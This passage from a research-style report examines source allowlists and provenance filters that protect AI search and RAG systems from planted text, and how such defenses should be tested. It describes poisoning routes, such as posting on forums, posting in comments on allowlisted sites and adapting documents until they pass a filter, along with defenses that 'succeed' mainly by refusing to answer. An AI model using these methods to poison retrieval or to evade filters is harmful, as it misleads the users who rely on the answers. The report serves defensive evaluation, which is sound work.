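| Length in words | 547 | 514 | −6% |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 | −3% |
| Quality grade | 4.30 | 4.26 | −1% |

Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so its reports simply rested on fewer sources.

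Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", but their figures barely support that. The drop is only 0.04 on a five-point scale, and they give no margin of error. The figures don't prove that blocking is harmless either, because the researchers warn that the grade mostly reflects how well the language model writes and that the diversity score misses much of what sets forum posts apart, such as first-hand accounts. For example, Comcast's help page describes the official procedure for cancelling a subscription, while customers' threads describe what happens when people try it. A report without the threads could earn the same grade and be less useful to someone trying to cancel.

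The averages also mix topics where forum pages often come up, such as canceling a service, with topics where they rarely do, such as supplements, and where a block can hardly matter. A block probably matters more for an agent that reads few pages. OmniThink retrieves about six pages per question, and a block would leave it with four or five, while STORM would still have about 23.

### Small gaps add up

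Many questions need more than one fact. If a list of sources covers a share p of the facts users need, and the gaps are random, it covers all the facts for an n-fact question with probability pⁿ. A list with 90% coverage would fully cover about 73% of three-fact questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

| Share of facts covered | One fact | Three facts | Ten facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
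| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |

Gaps tend to cluster, because a list with one good page on a drug probably has others. If they clustered completely, a three-fact question would be covered 90% of the time, the same as a one-fact question. The true figure lies between 73% and 90%, so a list that seems nearly complete for simple questions can still leave gaps in most long reports.

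Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured coverage for Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland website that answers questions about the European Union. The university was reviving the site for Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. The team generated 287 questions from the public debate, and Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once from an archive of about 670 expert-written articles and once from open web search. Five social-science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

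The reviewers found that web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time and archive answers 48.5%. Of the 179 questions for which they reviewed both versions, the web alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8.

When the archive fell short, the model usually admitted it. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the material didn't contain enough information. For a public service, that is a much better failure than a confident guess. Archive answers that did address the question held up well:

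| Answers that addressed the question | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The other comparisons favor the archive, but the questions answered from the archive were different and perhaps easier, and Einarsson and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

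The web's wider coverage brought in weaker sources. Reviewers flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they read. Most of those flags came from one reviewer, so the rate is approximate.

The web-search prompt already listed trusted domains and asked the model to prefer them. In a separate test, the team ran the same questions with and without the list. Listed domains received 21% of citations with the list and 12% without it. A list in the prompt therefore reduces coverage only slightly, mainly because the model mostly doesn't follow it.

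### How lists fall behind events

Nobody had updated the Icelandic archive since 2013, so its age could explain the missing answers, but the evidence is mixed. Reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date, and they did so in 16 of 262 answers (6%), so age was seldom a problem when the archive could give an answer. The archive left 59% of questions about positions in the current debate unanswered, which is consistent with its being too old. But it also left 55% of questions about historical context unanswered, and some of that history predates 2013. The archive's small size probably explains as many of the missing answers as its age does.

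How much a restriction delays new information depends on whether the operator approves whole domains or individual documents. If a news agency's domain is on the list, its new articles become available as soon as the search engine finds them. If staff have to approve each document, every update is delayed until they do. The fire-safety amendment in He's tests would have been delayed this way if the filter had worked as intended. A list of domains also needs less upkeep than a list of pages, since Zhang and Xiao found that a larger share of domains than of pages stayed in the election-related search results throughout their sample.

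A domain list delays new sites because they have no record to judge. If an operator reviews the list every 90 days, a new site waits 45 days on average, even if the review takes no time. If the site matters only during a ten-day emergency, the chance that a review falls within those ten days is 10 ÷ 90, or about 11%.

In Iceland, web answers cited esbvaktin.is more than any other site. A doctoral student built this fact-checking project to follow the referendum debate. Reviewers flagged 10% of its 84 citations, well below the rate for the weaker outlets. A reputation list drawn up before the campaign could hardly have included it.

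Operators can admit new sources sooner by using links from sources they already trust. If a listed ministry links to a new emergency site in its own text, that is decent evidence that the site is genuine, and the operator can admit it provisionally with an expiry date. A link in a comment on the ministry's page shouldn't count, because the ministry hasn't endorsed it. Search engines ignore links marked nofollow for the same reason.

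### Which publishers get left out

Lists of rated publishers cover some parts of the world much better than others. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models, collected between March and May 2025 on a website where people compare two AI search answers. About 9% led to news sites. Lin and colleagues' combined rating of 11,520 domains omitted 28.5% of the cited news domains, and these received about 19% of the news citations.

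The gaps show up even among popular sites. Of the 20 news sites that Google's models cited most, five have no rating and one has a low one. An allowlist that required a high rating would remove all six:

| Site | Share of Google's news citations | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| indiatimes.com (India) | 4.3% | low |
| 163.com (China) | 1.5% | none |
| cbr.com (entertainment) | 1.4% | none |
| screenrant.com (entertainment) | 1.3% | none |
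| sina.com.cn (China) | 1.1% | none |
| livemint.com (India) | 1.0% | none |

The six sites together received 10.6% of Google's news citations, a third of what the top 20 received. Four of the six are Indian or Chinese, so users in those countries would lose far more under the rule than users in the United States. The rule would exclude the sites mostly because raters hadn't judged them, which is no evidence against them.

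Political leaning is harder to assess. Yang classified outlets as left, center or right by which Twitter users shared their links, using accounts matched to American voter registrations. Depending on the provider, 73% to 85% of citations went to centrist outlets, 14.5% to 26.3% to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to 1.2% to right-leaning outlets. The imbalance remained when Yang controlled for the topic and intent of the questions, but an observational study can't show whether it comes from the search engine, the model or the range of articles available.

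Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, seem to contradict this. They ran 24,000 searches across 243 countries and found that Google's AI Overviews cited more right-leaning and centrist sources, and fewer left-leaning ones, than Google's ordinary results did. The Overviews also cited more low-credibility sources. Both studies can be right because Yang compared left with right within AI answers, while Aral and colleagues compared AI answers with ordinary search results, which earlier audits had found to lean left.

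Neither result should be read as a fixed property of a product. In the Icelandic web answers, the cited news outlets had audiences politically to the right of the population, and the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, never appeared in 287 answers. Within a few days of that test, the same team put the same questions to the same model, with nearly the same prompt but a different format for listing citations. In that test, the outlets' audiences matched the population, and RÚV received 50 citations. If a change of format can shift the balance this much, an operator's source rules could also shift it unintentionally.

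Small publishers get mixed treatment too. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews sent readers to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary search did, and to little-visited sites less often. Two other comparisons found the opposite for most products. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that the typical site ranked about 3,800th in popularity for Gemini and about 750th for Google's ordinary search, with ChatGPT close to Google. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also finds that most AI engines cite less popular sites. These studies used different products and questions, so it is too broad to say that AI search favors big publishers. A strict reputation list would nearly always favor big publishers, because raters start with sites that many people read.

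### One side of an argument

A list that rates every source correctly can still produce one-sided answers. In Iceland, only two of the cited news outlets had audiences that leaned nationalist, and reviewers flagged both. They flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster with a declared position against the EU. Their complaints concerned editorial standards, such as opinion presented as reporting, and may well have been fair. But a blocklist built from the flags would have removed much of the opposing side from answers about a referendum on the EU. Those outlets are first-hand sources on what opponents of membership argue.

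Einarsson and colleagues concede that people might see their reviewers as pro-EU. They object to an approved list mainly because it gives editorial power to whoever maintains it, which is awkward for a public body. (Iceland's foreign ministry funds the service, though the service is editorially independent.) They prefer to show readers where answers come from, or to let users choose which domains a search may use. The second option respects users' judgment, but it also lets them exclude every source that might correct their mistakes.

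Commercial products face a similar tension between protection and balance. Mochizuki and colleagues found that GPT-5 relies on parties' own sites, which protects well against outsiders but gives users mostly the party's account of itself. Gemini, the system most open to easily edited pages, also cited rival parties most often (12.4% of its citations for American parties), and readers would expect to find criticism on those parties' pages.

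### Publishers that keep AI crawlers out

Even a good list of trusted publishers will include some that are unavailable. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, though earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally comply. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reputable with those of 710 sites that it rates as sources of misinformation.

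Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share rose from 23% to nearly 60% for reputable sites and from 4.6% to 9.2% for misinformation sites.

The study is mainly about training data, and many of these bans don't affect retrieval. OpenAI's GPTBot, the crawler that publishers bar most often, collects text for training. ChatGPT-User matters more here because it fetches a page when a user's request calls for it. About 45% of reputable sites barred it by May 2025, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. The sample had almost five working reputable sites for each working misinformation site. If ChatGPT-User obeyed every ban, that ratio would fall below three to one among the sites it could open.

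The difference between reputable and misinformation sites is smaller in practice than in the files, because some sites refuse crawlers without announcing it. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. For another crawler name, Anthropic-AI, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. The team didn't observe any real AI crawlers, and Media Bias/Fact Check covers mainly English-language outlets. A publisher that bars crawlers may also license the same articles to an AI company.

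How much a ban matters depends on how many listed outlets carry the same fact. If each outlet has a 45% chance of barring the fetcher, and they decide independently, then

P(at least one copy is readable) = 1 − 0.45ⁿ

where n is the number of outlets with the fact. That gives 55% for one outlet, 80% for two and 91% for three. A story carried by every national newspaper will get through. A council decision that only the town's newspaper reported has little better than an even chance.

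### Fewer sources are bigger targets

When a system relies on fewer sources, an attacker gains more by compromising any one of them. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models gave 67.3% of their news citations to 20 outlets, and 22.8% to Reuters alone. The top 20 received 31.9% of the news citations from Google's models and 28.5% from Perplexity's. OpenAI's models also cited the highest share of well-rated outlets (96.2%, against 92.2% and 89.7%). This would be expected if selecting for quality reduces the range of outlets cited, but three providers are too few to establish that. OpenAI has licensing agreements with several outlets in its top 20, including the Associated Press and the Financial Times, which may explain part of the concentration.

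A search system can cite many references and still rely heavily on a few sites. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) finds that Baidu's Chinese-language overviews drew on fewer sites than Google's and relied more heavily on some of them. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compares five search systems on 11,000 real queries and finds that they can use very different sources for the same query. So an attacker who wants to reach one product's users has to find out which sites that product relies on, which is easier when it relies heavily on a few.

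An example with invented numbers shows how using fewer sources changes the risk of planted text. One system draws evenly on 1,000 ordinary sites, and attackers plant text on 10% of them each year. Another draws evenly on 20 carefully run sites, and attackers plant text on 1% of them each year.

| | 1,000 ordinary sites | 20 careful sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of citations from corrupted sites | 10% | 1% |
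| Share of citations affected by one corrupted site | 0.1% | 5% |

The short list reduces the average damage to a tenth but makes each successful attack fifty times as far-reaching. The 1% estimate is also too optimistic, because attackers who know the list will concentrate on it.

Anyone trying to get content onto a listed site will look for the easiest way in, which may not require a break-in. Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, received about 9% of all citations in the test that had the trusted list in the prompt. It also publishes opinion pieces by members of the public, in a separate section from its reporting. Every Vísir page that the reviewers called untrustworthy was one of those pieces. Blocking the whole portal would also exclude its reporting. If the opinion section has its own path in the site's addresses and the search tool supports path entries, an operator can exclude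 only that section.

### When the cost is worth paying

The cost of a strict list varies mostly with how many independent publishers have the answer and how quickly it changes.

| Kind of question | Cost of a strict list | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Building rules, drug labels, tax forms | small | a few official bodies publish the text, and everyone else copies it |
| Major international news | small | several listed agencies report it, often within minutes |
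| Contested politics | small for facts, large for balance | raters may exclude most outlets on one side |
| Breaking news in one place | large | early accounts come from residents and from new or unrated sites |
| Local services and events | large | one small outlet may be the only source |
| Products, restaurants, canceling a service | large | much of the first-hand experience is on forums and review sites |

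The last row also covers the kind of question that Zhang and colleagues targeted with their invented businesses, so the questions hurt most by blocking forums are among those that attackers have most reason to target.

One compromise is to search the trusted list first and the open web only when the list has no answer. The Icelandic results allow a rough estimate of the effect. The archive failed on at least 82 of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both versions, so the system would have searched the web for at least 46% of them. If reviewers flagged those web answers at the usual rate of 35%, about 16% of all answers would contain an untrustworthy or irrelevant web source, less than half the rate for web search alone. Coverage would be at least as good as the web's.

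An attacker can exploit this compromise by targeting questions the list doesn't cover. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 NewsGuard audit in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of sites in a third of the responses tested. Later research attributed such citations mostly to niche questions on which few authoritative sources exist. Those are the questions a trusted list most often fails to cover, so the fallback would send them to the open web.

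The system therefore needs a rule for when it may widen the search. For a question about brunch, it can search the web and label what it finds. If Dana asks for a supplier's bank account and the approved records don't have it, the system should tell her so and not search further.

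## How should an origin-based defense be tested?

If Dana's assistant tells her that it has no approved record of a supplier's bank account, it doesn't give her the attacker's account number, but she still can't pay the supplier. A test that counts only successful attacks would credit the defense for that refusal and miss the unpaid supplier. Attack success rate is nevertheless the most common measure in this field, according to *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems.

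### Three ways to score zero

Suppose an attacker posts one false answer on a public forum for each of 100 health questions. An undefended assistant retrieves the planted post for 60 of the questions and repeats its claim in 30 answers. Three defended versions then answer the same questions. All the numbers are invented:

| | Allowlist without the forum | Refuses when sources disagree | Labels every passage with its source |
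|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post retrieved | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Planted claim repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused to answer | 15 | 70 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 75 | 27 | 92 |
| Wrong for another reason | 10 | 3 | 6 |

All three systems have an attack success rate of 0%. The allowlist kept the planted posts out but missed some answers that no listed site had. The second system refused every time it retrieved a planted post and answered barely a quarter of the questions correctly. The third gave the model a planted post on 60 questions, and the model answered all 60 correctly.

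The zeros also differ as evidence about the model. If the third model repeated planted claims 5% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 60 tries would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so its true rate is probably below 5%. The model in the allowlist test never read a planted post, so that test sets no such limit and can't be used to predict what the model would do with a post that got in by another route.

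### Four answers to each question

A test can separate these cases by running the same questions with and without the planted text, and with and without the defense. *Prevented is Not Protected* did this for 100 questions each from the HotpotQA and Natural Questions sets, keeping the model and the attacker's chosen answer the same throughout.

They tested three defenses that process retrieved passages. KeywordAgg has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. TrustRAG, which is unrelated to Liu, Che and Li's design for signed scores of the same name, discards suspicious passages and has the model reconcile the rest with its own knowledge. The third is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence. None of them uses provenance, but the same experimental design would work for a source filter.

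On HotpotQA, with one planted passage per question, 60 of the 100 undefended answers contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG removed it from 20 of them, which looks like a one-third reduction. But TrustRAG also produced 20 answers that contained the attacker's answer where the undefended answer hadn't:

net reduction = answers that lost the attacker's text − answers that gained it = 20 − 20 = 0

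KeywordAgg also had a net change of zero, with 15 cases in each direction. A test that counts only how many successful attacks the defense stops would miss the gains.

The runs without planted text showed another drawback. The attacker's answer appeared in 17 answers from the undefended system and 29 from TrustRAG. This can happen without an attack because the attacker's answer may be a plausible mistake, or a name that a long answer mentions in passing, and TrustRAG's answers tend to be long.

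Measuring only how much an attack changes the results from these clean runs can be misleading. Planting text raised the undefended count from 17 to 60, an increase of 43, and TrustRAG's count from 29 to 60, an increase of 31. TrustRAG's increase is smaller by 12 answers only because it did worse on clean questions, so a test report needs to include all four counts.

### Repeating a claim or endorsing it

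The counts so far treat an attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's text. The researchers read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed that result. The defense appeared to succeed in 20 pairs and fail in the other 20, but only 16 of the successes and 6 of the failures were real. In the other 14 apparent failures, the answer mentioned the attacker's claim but questioned or rejected it.

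They then had another language model judge whether each saved answer endorsed the claim. The table shows the number of answers out of 100, with one planted passage per question:

| | HotpotQA, contains the claim | HotpotQA, endorses it | Natural Questions, contains the claim | Natural Questions, endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
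| Caution in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG looks useless by the first rule but is the best defense by the second. On Natural Questions, it ranks second by the first rule and first by the second. The judge was unsure about 10 of TrustRAG's answers on HotpotQA and 11 on Natural Questions, but even if all of those endorsed the claim, TrustRAG would still have the fewest endorsements. The cautionary sentence made results worse by either rule, so an operator shouldn't assume that such an instruction is harmless.

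The choice of rule matters a lot for source labels, because a good label should lead to answers such as "A forum post gives 500 mg, but the health agency gives 200 mg." A rule that looks for the attacker's text counts such an answer as a successful attack. The rule that He used made the opposite mistake by counting answers as safe when they gave the official stair width and then presented a false amendment as current.

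Fewer endorsements don't prove that TrustRAG's answers are useful, either. On 200 separate clean questions from HotpotQA, the judge couldn't rate 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 of the answers produced without the defense. The researchers conclude that TrustRAG's effect on ordinary questions is unresolved.

They also report a mistake of their own that would have made KeywordAgg look more effective than it was. An early version of their software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final answers. On HotpotQA, the defense seemed to let the attacker's text through in 23 answers with one planted passage and 26 with five. When they counted the complete answers, the totals were 60 and 91. Because they had kept the full output of every run, they could correct the error without running the models again.

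### What the attacker is allowed to do

In the invented example, the attacker posted on a forum that the allowlist excludes. If the attacker moves to the comment section of an allowlisted newspaper, the posts get through, and the allowlist system has no other defense. If it then retrieves and repeats the posts as often as the undefended assistant did, the number of successful attacks rises from 0 to 30. The labeled system's score would depend on whether the label is "reader comment" or only the newspaper's name.

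A test of a source filter has to state which sources the attacker can write to. In the reranking test by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, every planted document carried a low-trust source type, so the test covers only attackers who never reach a more trusted one. Posting with a free account, renting a newspaper's subdomain and breaking into an editor's account take very different amounts of money and effort. Reporting results for each route separately is more useful than a single average, which would hide which one works.

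A defense's success can also depend on the number of planted texts. *Prevented is Not Protected* tests two detectors that refuse to answer when they find unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage per question, but none of 96 with five. The five planted passages had taken all five retrieval places, leaving no genuine passage to stand out from. A trust score that relies on agreement between sources could fail in the same way, so its test should also vary how many sources the attacker controls.

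The test should also include an attacker who knows the list. Kumar and Sahaym assume that the attacker knows the defense's method and thresholds, and can ask the system questions to find out whether a planted document got through. They tested their own filter, which judges documents by their text, against such an attacker. With up to 500 tries per document, 97.7% of the planted documents passed the filter, compared with 3% before the attacker adapted them. An attacker could learn much of a source list with less effort, by reading which sites the system cites.

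This suggests testing a source filter twice. In the first run, the attacker chooses sites without knowing which ones the filter permits. In the second, the attacker looks at the permitted sites that the system already retrieves for the question and chooses the one that is easiest to write to. The first run measures protection against careless spam, and the second comes closer to measuring what a determined attacker would achieve.

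The researchers also have to decide which metadata the attacker can forge. Kumar and Sahaym let the attacker choose all of a document's text and the metadata supplied with it, but not the identity that the system records when the document arrives. A test could give planted files a ministry's name as author, a false date and a look-alike domain, then check whether any of these changes the recorded origin. If the attacker can also change the recorded identity, the test is measuring a break-in to the record-keeping, and the researchers should report that.

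Before running any defense, researchers can check how well the source field alone separates planted documents from genuine ones. If it separates them perfectly, as with Kumar and Sahaym's simulated sources, a filter that uses the field will succeed because of how the researchers built the test.

The same problem affects tests of content filters. RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's planted passages. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question that opens each passage, it missed 76.3%.

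A test should count refusals separately, especially since some of the defenses in He's tests stopped attacks mainly by refusing. But some refusals are correct, so the test should include both questions the system should decline and questions it should answer.

An attacker may also want the assistant to refuse to answer. In the invented example, anyone who plants one contradiction can stop the second assistant from answering a question, but an attack success rate that counts only answers repeating the planted claim would still be zero. Kumar and Sahaym list causing refusals among the attacker's possible goals, along with getting honest documents blocked and lowering the trust scores of honest sources.

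### Five measures to report together

These measures cover the ways in which a low attack success rate can mislead:

| Measure | How to count it | What goes unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | attacked runs in which planted text reached the model ÷ all attacked runs | the model never faced the attack |
| Adoption | answers that endorse the planted claim ÷ runs in which the text reached the model | the answer only mentions the claim, or the model resists it without help from the filter |
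| Refusals | refused questions ÷ all questions, with separate figures for attacked and clean runs | the defense works by not answering |
| Clean accuracy | correct answers ÷ all clean questions, counting wrongful refusals as errors | the defense spoils answers that nobody attacked |
| Legitimate documents excluded | genuine documents that the defense removed ÷ genuine documents that would otherwise have reached the model | the filter blocks nearly everything |

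Each figure needs a counterpart from the same system without the defense.

Many papers omit the last measure. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defenses, and 12 gave no rate of wrongly blocked documents at the setting the defense would use in practice. They say that a filter that catches every planted text by blocking more than half of the genuine ones is not a detector. They also ran TrustRAG's released filter on PoisonedRAG's passages. It removed 99% of the planted passages, but it left the model with no passages for 84 of the 100 questions.

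A test of a source filter should include genuine updates and pages from new or unrated publishers, since the filter is most likely to remove these. If two filters exclude different shares of genuine documents, a direct comparison of their attack success rates favors the stricter one. Kumar and Sahaym recommend first setting both filters to the same rate of wrongly blocked documents.

### How little evidence there is

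Few studies test origin checks in this way, and there is little research on keeping planted text out of a corpus. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that start by planting material in the knowledge base, but only four of the 56 defense papers focus on the knowledge base's integrity, provenance or repair. Of those four, RAGForensics and *Who Taught the Lie?* look for the passages responsible after an attack, and only Proof-Carrying Answers and D-RAG aim to prevent one.

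The count of four leaves out some work on origin because the survey assigns each paper to one stage of the pipeline. For example, RA-RAG weights sources by how often they agree, but the survey counts it as a retrieval defense. Experts also chose most of the survey's 135 works from 552 eligible ones, so the counts cover only part of the eligible literature. Even with a generous recount, there would still be far more work on planting text than on controlling what enters the corpus.

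In 31 of the 64 attack papers, the attacker aims beyond a fixed set of known questions or records, for example by trying to slant every future answer about a company. Only two of the 56 defense papers address such attacks, and both mainly protect private data from leaking. A source filter is a natural candidate for testing against these attacks, because its decision doesn't depend on the wording of the question. Researchers could plant text about a topic and then ask questions that the attacker had never seen.

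Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers, including work on privacy and copyright, and found that 39 assume an attacker who can write to the corpus. In 11, the attacker can send several queries and adapt each one to the system's responses. Papers on poisoning and similar attacks test against adaptive attackers better than the rest do, and about half of them do so reasonably well.

Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) report that their defense improved protection. Researchers almost always test their own defenses against attacks they set up themselves, and 72 of the papers give no adequate measure of uncertainty. *Prevented is Not Protected* does give margins of error, and these account for the fact that its 100 questions share planted passages in groups of ten, which makes them less informative than 100 separate attacks.

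The usual test data are poorly suited to origin checks. The two question sets that Liu and colleagues found most often, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, take their passages from Wikipedia, so all the genuine text comes from one domain. Researchers testing a source filter on them have to invent the sources, as Li and Chen did, and the sources they choose largely determine the result. A better test would use pages collected from the live web with their real addresses, authors and edit histories, and would add the planted text to sites where an outsider could have posted it.
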